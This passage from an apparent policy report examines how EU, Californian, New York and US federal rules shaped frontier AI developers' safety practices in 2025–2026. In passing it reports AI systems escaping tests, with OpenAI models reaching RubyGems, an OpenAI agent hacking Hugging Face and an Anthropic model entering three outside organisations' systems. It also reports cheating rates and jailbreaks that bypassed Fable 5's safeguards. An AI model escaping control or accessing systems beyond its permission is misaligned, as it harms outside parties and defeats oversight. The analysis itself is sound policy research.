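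| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None found; probably over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | None found; probably over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | C | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
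| xAI | F | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyber alone (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The grades match the test results for xAI but not for Google. The index places Google DeepMind close behind OpenAI and gives it the same C+ for risk assessment as OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet an attacker could break Google's model for at most about a fiftieth of what FAR.AI estimated it would cost to break the two strongest models. Google's two results from Gray Swan also differ almost eightfold. Because the index gives each company one grade for its practices, it can miss differences between the models people use.

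Tests also have limits. FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures measure the cost of searching with its own tools, and that a skilled attacker could find many more successful attacks. A model that withstood FAR.AI's attacks might fail against others. Developers could also train a model to resist the attacks in a public test, which is a good reason for FAR.AI to keep some of its attacks secret. Testing a released model also reveals little about how a company treats its unreleased models or whether it would delay a dangerous one, both of which the index tries to assess.

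A poor test result gives a developer a more specific problem to fix than a low grade for governance. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a defence that other developers already use. It turned those defences into a minimum standard and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. A developer that failed the standard would then risk losing a contract as well as its reputation.

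## The EU AI Act's staged dates and their postponement

Unlike grading bodies, officials who enforce the European Union's AI Act can fine a developer or take its model off the market. The Act became law in August 2024, but its duties and penalties start in stages. Companies that make *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, had duties from August 2025 and faced fines from August 2026, as planned. Companies that make AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing also had a deadline in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days before it gave them until December 2027.

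### The original calendar

The dates below come from the Act as first passed, as reproduced by Springlex. Most of the reasons for them come from *Recital 179*, an explanatory note in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu.

| Date | What starts to apply | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on uses such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour | The risk is unacceptable, and a ban can affect civil lawsuits before regulators enforce it |
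| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models; rules setting up the supervisory bodies | Models are improving quickly, and supervisors must be working before most rules apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for stand-alone high-risk systems; fines for makers of general-purpose models | General start date, two years after the Act became law |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices; duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | More time to adapt |

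Even the bans had a short grace period, because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect six months after they did. Makers of general-purpose models got a full year, because legislators excluded the one article that allows fines on them from the penalties that began in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes that year as time for companies to comply while its AI Office built the structures and skills needed to enforce the rules.

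Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer could in theory have gained two years by releasing a model a day early. This matters less for frontier developers than it would for carmakers, because frontier developers replace their leading models within months, and few people will still be using a model from early 2025 when its exemption ends.

The maximum fine for a maker of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's news service. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

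### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties of model makers in general terms. Makers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the *systemic risks* their models pose (roughly, risks of large-scale harm). The Code of Practice describes how companies can meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

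Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that the Code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. The Commission kept the August start date for the duties, so companies had 23 days to read the Code before then.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties behind it are compulsory. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while companies that refuse to sign must show it another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gave companies an advantage as soon as they signed, a year before anyone could fine them for ignoring the duties.

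Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies signed at the start. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission at one point listed 28 full signatories. A later copy of its list has 21, with eight names gone and one new. None of the eight was a frontier developer.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI." Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest as "overreach." No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. The American government also objected and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

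Many of these choices followed what companies had already done. Seven of the twelve developers that had published a safety framework by March 2025 signed at least the safety chapter. One was xAI, which already had a draft and so had partly prepared what the chapter required. The chapters it refused would have added disclosure and copyright obligations. Refusing them gained xAI little in law, since the duties apply regardless, and The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* notes that companies outside the Code lose legal certainty.

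Signing is also weak evidence of the quality of a company's safety work. Mistral signed all three chapters, yet it received an F in the July 2026 AI Safety Index and had still not published a safety framework. It may have given the AI Office documents that the index's reviewers never saw.

### The year without fines

Until August 2026 the AI Office could "engage informally with providers," according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how they assess and reduce risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler recalls the approach as very cooperative, though as a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, he saw it from their side.

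These exchanges are mostly confidential, and outsiders cannot tell how much the companies changed because of them. But the maker of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training data, following a template from the Commission.

In March 2026, seven months after that duty began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed the only five summaries they had found (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). Four passed, including those from the open-source company Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

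Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), counted the public summaries again on 7 August, five days after fines became possible. The number had risen to 39, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI each had at least one summary.

The two counts allow only a rough before-and-after comparison. Companies had released more models by August, and the lab complains that the summaries are very hard to find, so its researchers may have missed some in March. Part of the earlier gap was also lawful because older models were exempt. The blogger Maynard thinks this exemption explains most of the gap, but he also found no summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which is too new to qualify. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from a group that campaigns for open access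 to knowledge, likewise describes three signatories of the Code that released new models without an adequate summary.

Much of the increase still seems best explained by developers waiting for the penalty. Small teams had already written good summaries, so the large developers could hardly have needed the extra months to build anything. Publishing has a different drawback for them, because it shows competitors and copyright holders what data they used, and waiting a year keeps that information secret for a year longer. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the large companies took advantage of the Commission's lack of enforcement powers, and the companies' behavior up to August is consistent with that.

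The August summaries also contained less than the law requires. Most scored a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so outsiders cannot work out which of its pages a model learned from. The template asks developers to list the websites they collected data from themselves, but none did. OpenAI published a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but not for the Sol version, though the lab acknowledges that OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol is built on Luna. The lab believed that about 20 models still had no summary, and MiniMax was the only Chinese company with one.

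Developers thus appear to have responded to the prospect of fines with documents that reveal fairly little, so their adoption is nominal even where the law requires only a document.

There is less evidence about costlier safety practices. The number of published safety frameworks stayed at twelve between March and December 2025, so the start of the duties that August did not lead to any new ones, although the Act requires companies to manage risks and not necessarily to publish their frameworks. By mid-2026 five developers had fuller versions. One was Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, so signing does not seem to have been the deciding factor. California's SB 53 had also taken effect that January, so the changes cannot be attributed to the European deadline alone.

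Companies also have to report serious incidents. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has since admitted that OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required. OpenAI had signed the Code and was already under the duty, but nobody could yet fine it for a breach. A single missed report does not establish how the company usually behaves, but it does show that the cooperative year left a gap in one of the duties most relevant to safety.

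### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission told companies that dialogue would remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice" after the grace period, and that the Office would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. These let it demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model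 once the public is using it. Some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the office.

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They included companies that had not published a training-data summary and others that had ignored the same questions a few months earlier, when they were asked informally and could be ignored without penalty. A company that ignores a formal request will receive a second one, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that too.

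The AI Office sent these first requests only weeks after a series of security incidents. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

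By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about the incidents, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated as the first real test of the rules. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests came within about three months of the Hugging Face hack, which is quick for a regulator. However, a request for information is a mild measure, and no stronger step has been reported so far.

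The office may also lack the legal authority to go further in such cases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, points out that lawmakers wrote the Act as a product law, centred on the moment a company places something on the market. A model that breaks out of a test may never have been placed on the market. The Commission replies that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. If Gori's doubts are justified, the Act's penalties would be weakest during development, when a company can most easily change a dangerous model.

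Pandit said recalls are difficult in practice because a developer can say that it has already fixed the problem or replaced the model, leaving little to recall. He would prefer that regulators specify precautions in advance, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem.

Staffing is another constraint. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers were adequate but that the office needed money, expertise and political backing to use them.

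### Why the high-risk rules moved

The Act's high-risk rules mostly affect companies other than frontier developers. They cover stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and biometrics, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. They are relevant here because the EU set a firm date for them, gave companies two years to prepare, and then postponed the date.

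The Act requires the maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, to manage the program's risks and make it accurate, but it leaves the technical details to *harmonised standards*. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially published, the authorities presume that it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company can also comply without following a standard, but it then has to work out what the law means and persuade an inspector that its interpretation is right.

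Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in committees of national experts, who have to reach a consensus. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for AI standards by April 2025. The EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so the committees began before they knew exactly what the standards had to cover, and they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in appointing national authorities and arranging for the bodies that check high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives both delays as its reasons for changing the Act's dates.

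The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, and lawmakers completed its adoption on 29 June. The text appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The table draws on a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
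| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems released before August 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| National test programmes, or "sandboxes", which governments must set up | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Not moved |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Not moved |
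| AI Office's power to fine those makers | August 2026 | Not moved |

Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or depicts the sexual abuse of children. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after publication, and apply to existing systems too. The EU was willing to give companies much less notice when the subject was urgent enough.

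It also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many chatbots. It can inspect the company's premises and make the company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum would be nearly €1.4 million a day. A daily charge costs the company money much sooner than a fine at the end of a long investigation.

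### What a postponement does to the companies

The argument for delay is that companies could not follow standards that did not yet exist. A company could have prepared for August 2026 by guessing what the committees would decide, but it might then have had to redo the work. Small companies would have found this hardest because they have fewer lawyers to interpret the law without standards. According to the regulation, keeping the date would have risked raising costs significantly, out of proportion to the benefit. Enforcement would also have been uneven, since some countries had nobody in place to enforce the Act.

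Companies that prepared on time have reason to object to the postponement. The Act's preamble had encouraged makers of high-risk systems to start complying early. Suppose one of them spent €1 million to be ready by August 2026. At the 20% discount rate used earlier, keeping that money for another 16 months would have been worth about €275,000. The company may also be paying for checks and records that its competitors can put off until late 2027. Some of this spending will have been useful anyway, for example if it improved the product or reassured customers, but the company would have been better off financially if it had assumed the date would slip.

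After one postponement, a developer may expect the next deadline to move too. In the invented example from the first section, a developer facing a penalty one year away would pay for a $20 million safety practice only if it was at least 80% sure that the deadline would hold. If it was 90% sure, the penalty would be worth $22.5 million to it today, and it would go ahead. If a postponement elsewhere in the same law then lowered its confidence to 70%, that value would fall to $17.5 million and it would wait.

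How much a postponement damages confidence should depend on the reason for it. The EU postponed the dates that depended on missing standards and kept the others. The deadline for frontier developers held, even though governments and companies had been arguing about the Act for months. These developers have less reason to doubt the schedule than the maker of a hiring tool, who now has to guess whether the standards committees will finish on time.

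The delay will also let some systems avoid the rules for much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that has sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The original Act had a similar exemption, but moving the date gives companies 16 more months to release systems that qualify, and a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer. Software that companies update often should lose its exemption fairly soon, while a system that rarely changes could keep it for years.

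It is harder to say what companies did with their preparations after the Commission proposed the delay. Between November 2025 and July 2026, they had to decide whether to keep working towards a date that would probably move but still stood in law. Cooley's advice after the Omnibus was "Do not stand down on compliance planning," which suggests that its lawyers expected some clients to be tempted to stop. Law firms earn money from such planning, and their advice does not show that companies followed it.

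After the US government cancelled its restraint rule in 1981, carmakers lost so much preparation time that the government could not restore the old date in 1983. A postponement can become irreversible in the same way, because companies that stop preparing then need the extra time.

### Fixed dates and dates that depend on standards

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start after it had issued a decision confirming that the standards and other compliance tools were available. The rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after that decision and those for AI in products twelve months after it. The proposal also set latest start dates of December 2027 and August 2028, in case the decision came late or never. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both rejected the flexible start, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas'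 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They made the latest dates the fixed start dates.

This gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 January 2027, for example, the stand-alone rules would have applied from July 2027. Under the final law, they apply from December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner.

A date that depends on standards is fairer to a company that wants to comply, since the company always gets some time with the finished document. But six months may be too short for anything that takes long to build, and the company cannot know when those months will begin. A company that dislikes a rule would also gain from every month of disagreement on the standards committees, where industry experts sit. The Commission would face lobbying over whether the standards were good enough and when to confirm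 that they were.

A fixed date lets companies plan budgets and product releases, and it gives the committees a deadline. Its weakness, as 2026 showed, is that the standards may not be ready in time. If they are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing rules that companies still find unclear and moving the date a second time. Under the regulation, the Commission is to have its guidance and other support ready "in due time", but the regulation cannot make the committees agree on the standards.

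Carmakers prepared for the 1984 rule on car restraints despite its uncertain final deadline, partly because the first step was small and close. This suggests that such a step can make a distant date more believable. The high-risk rules have no such step, so a company that makes stand-alone systems has nothing to do under them until December 2027, when they all start to apply at once. The EU could have asked for a modest part of the work first, such as a written risk assessment, which a company can begin without a finished technical standard.

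The EU could also have treated high-risk systems as it treated general-purpose models, by keeping the August 2026 date for the duties and postponing only the penalties. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was also ten weeks late, but this did little damage because companies had a year to apply it before anyone could fine them. This approach would have recognised the companies that had prepared on time and put some pressure on the rest. It would not have solved the shortage of national authorities, and companies would still have had to interpret the law without standards. Judging by the training-data summaries, many would have waited for the fines to begin.

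## American state laws and federal release controls

Europe gave frontier developers two years' notice of its first fines. American developers got three months' notice of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and about a year's notice of New York's RAISE Act. They got no notice in June 2026, when the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after releasing them. The state laws are fairly predictable but carry small fines. The federal action was immediate and expensive, and Anthropic had little way of knowing how to avoid it.

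### The laws in California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS, finds that the bills that demanded the most of developers failed, while milder ones close to existing industry practice became law. Legislators left SB 1047's full-shutdown provisions out of SB 53. In July 2025 they added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53, but they removed it from the final text.

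*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The EU's safety duties start at a tenth of that figure. The California law places stricter duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

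A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

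New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks. According to CSIS, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
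| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Must cover ten topics | Must go into more detail |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

Illinois has since approved a similar law, SB 315, that makes outside evaluation compulsory.

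California's whistleblower rules address the problem of detecting breaches that only employees can see. Staff who work on risk can report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities without losing their jobs. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them each month on the investigation.

California's rules on reporting incidents are narrow. Developers must report a stolen or uncontrolled model only if someone dies or is injured. They must report a model that deceives them only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in May 2026, European law required a report, but California's probably did not unless the models had deceived the company in this way. Reports also bring developers little bad publicity, because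 they are exempt from California's public records law and the state's yearly summary, due from January 2027, will not name companies.

### Making companies keep their own promises

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework of rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them, up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The state can also fine a developer for making a materially misleading statement about whether it has followed its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

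The developer may still change its rules, but if the change is significant, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the law does not prevent a developer from weakening its policy in this way.

The first public accusation of a violation came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that its own framework rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the campaign group that had graded the Seoul pledges, said the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

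OpenAI replied that the model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it could not do so. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure how well the model could work independently for long periods and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who later criticised Anthropic's rewrite, did not think OpenAI's original wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

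This case supports a common objection to such laws: a company will make vaguer promises once it can be fined for breaking them. The size of the fine makes this more likely, because a fine far too small to make a developer keep an expensive promise can still be large enough to make it edit the promise. Suppose a developer has promised a safeguard that would delay a release at a cost of $20 million. Breaking the promise would bring a fine of at most $1 million per violation and some embarrassment, while rewriting it beforehand would take a few hours of lawyers' time and a published explanation.

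The evidence that the law has made safety frameworks vaguer is mixed. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that the frameworks were already vague before anyone could enforce them. OpenAI relied on wording already in its framework, so the dispute shows that vague language is useful to a company, but not that the law caused it.

Developers changed their frameworks around the time SB 53 took effect. By mid-2026 the leading American developers had fuller frameworks, but most had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. That fits a narrower version of the objection, in which enforcement makes frameworks longer but discourages the promises that would be hardest to keep. SB 53 may not have caused these changes, though, since European deadlines were also approaching and Anthropic gave other reasons for changing its promise.

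Legislators can limit the problem by setting minimum requirements, because vague wording is less useful to a company that has to meet a standard somebody else wrote. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its model weights, but lets it choose how well to protect them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must at least defend against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state. They must also give outside evaluators adequate time with a new model, and the Code recommends at least 20 working days. Compulsory outside evaluation, as in Illinois, could also help, because an evaluator might notice an ambiguous promise before the company has a model ready to sell.

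Even so, SB 53 has made existing promises more useful to critics. Before 2026, the Midas Project could only have embarrassed OpenAI over its framework, but now it can also ask the attorney general to act. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that an alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law required so little of companies.

California's fines are unlikely to make developers do expensive safety work. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for any larger company. The EU can fine developers up to 3%. A developer that cared only about money would need to expect 20 maximum fines before it spent $20 million on a safeguard. The law is more likely to make developers write safety documents, which most leading developers were already doing. California's legislators acknowledged in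 the law that safety frameworks were already standard practice at the major companies, but found that some did not report enough.

### The threat of a federal override

Developers had some reason to wait to see whether the state laws would survive. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation and dropped it. On 11 December President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also tied some federal funding to states' AI laws, as the law firm Orrick explained in *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). It directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a national law that would override state ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The White House repeated this aim in its recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

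The frontier developers do not seem to have waited to see whether a court or Congress would cancel SB 53, which took effect three weeks after the order. By February OpenAI was defending its compliance in public, and the fuller frameworks came out over the following months. These documents are quick and cheap to produce compared with a secure data centre, so a company would have lost little if the law had been cancelled. The RAISE Act adds little work for a company that already complies with SB 53, apart from faster reporting and a more detailed framework.

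The threat would probably do more to delay slow, expensive work, such as building stronger security to meet a state deadline in 2028. The federal government would not have to win in court or pass a bill to have this effect.

California's Office of Emergency Services can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. Until such a standard exists, the developer must follow the state rule.

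### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House prepared an order on early access to such models but abruptly postponed it in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

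Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. It also does not define a covered model, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

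The government acted against Anthropic long before that date.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
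| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | The date OpenAI set for the public release of GPT-5.6 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

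The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its own evidence. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July and did not find one, which gives Anthropic some independent support but does not settle how serious Amazon's narrower method was.

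Within 18 days, Anthropic changed its safeguards by training a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had not yet carried out these promises, some of which extended work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

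No fine or law described so far has changed a frontier developer's safeguards as quickly, but the change may not have been worth making. If Anthropic's account is right, the company disrupted legitimate work to block something people could already do with other models. A government that acts within days has little time to check whether it has identified the right problem.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

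The action against Anthropic may also have influenced OpenAI, its largest rival. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 companies.

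OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, but that accepting it seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no such permission and that they alone decided when to release a model.

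Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it knew what might happen if it refused. The argument is plausible, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. But the White House's request was fairly small, and a company that wanted good relations with the government might have accepted a 13-day delay even without a threat.

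Conner concedes that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by the courts. He worries that officials could use an unwritten power to favour companies they like. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, which makes it harder to tell whether security was the only motive. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, likewise criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

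The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, in Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether participating developers could also share their models with foreign governments. The last question affects an existing safety practice, because British government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release.

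Some of this secrecy is avoidable. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for officials to keep the hacking tests classified but announce a threshold, based on computing power or a model's abilities, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. California's threshold works roughly this way, since a company can calculate its training compute before it starts training.

### What developers can learn from each

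The federal controls removed nearly all of the delay before the incentive acted. Anthropic lost sales of its best model within three days of releasing it, whereas SB 53 took effect almost a year after it was proposed, and any fine would come later. The arithmetic in the first section implies that an immediate penalty should give a developer a much stronger reason to act than a delayed one.

That arithmetic assumed that the safety practice would remove the risk of a penalty, but the incentive depends on how much the practice reduces that risk. Suppose again that a practice costs $20 million and the penalty is $100 million. If the practice lowers a developer's risk of the penalty from 30% to zero, it saves the developer $30 million on average. If officials act unpredictably and the practice lowers the risk only to 25%, it saves $5 million on average. The penalty would then have to be $400 million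 to justify the spending, even if it were imposed the next day.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the reduction can be small. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the staff working on Fable's cyber safeguards. It had also tested them for thousands of hours with the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private groups. None of this prevented the withdrawal. A rival might reasonably conclude that talking to officials offers more protection than another layer of safeguards, and OpenAI's conduct in late June is consistent with that.

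Developers can also learn lessons that have little to do with safety. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to consider whether they needed a way to check users' nationality. A company with such a system could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans in June, which would have reduced its losses without making the model any safer.

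Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer knows what it must publish, when an incident report is due and how large the fine can be. It can start work before the deadline and be fairly sure that the work will count toward compliance. Its lawyers may still disagree with the state about ambiguous wording in the documents it publishes, but the developer wrote those documents and can clarify them.

The federal order concerns hacking ability, while SB 53 also covers biological and other weapons and models that escape control. California's requirements extend to models a company uses only internally. The federal framework gives officials access shortly before a model reaches outside partners, which may be too late to influence how the developer trains or tests it.

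By the end of June, the uncertainty had made some people in the industry wish for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies that had welcomed Trump's promise of light regulation now had to follow requests that could change from week to week.

### Anthropic's draft bill

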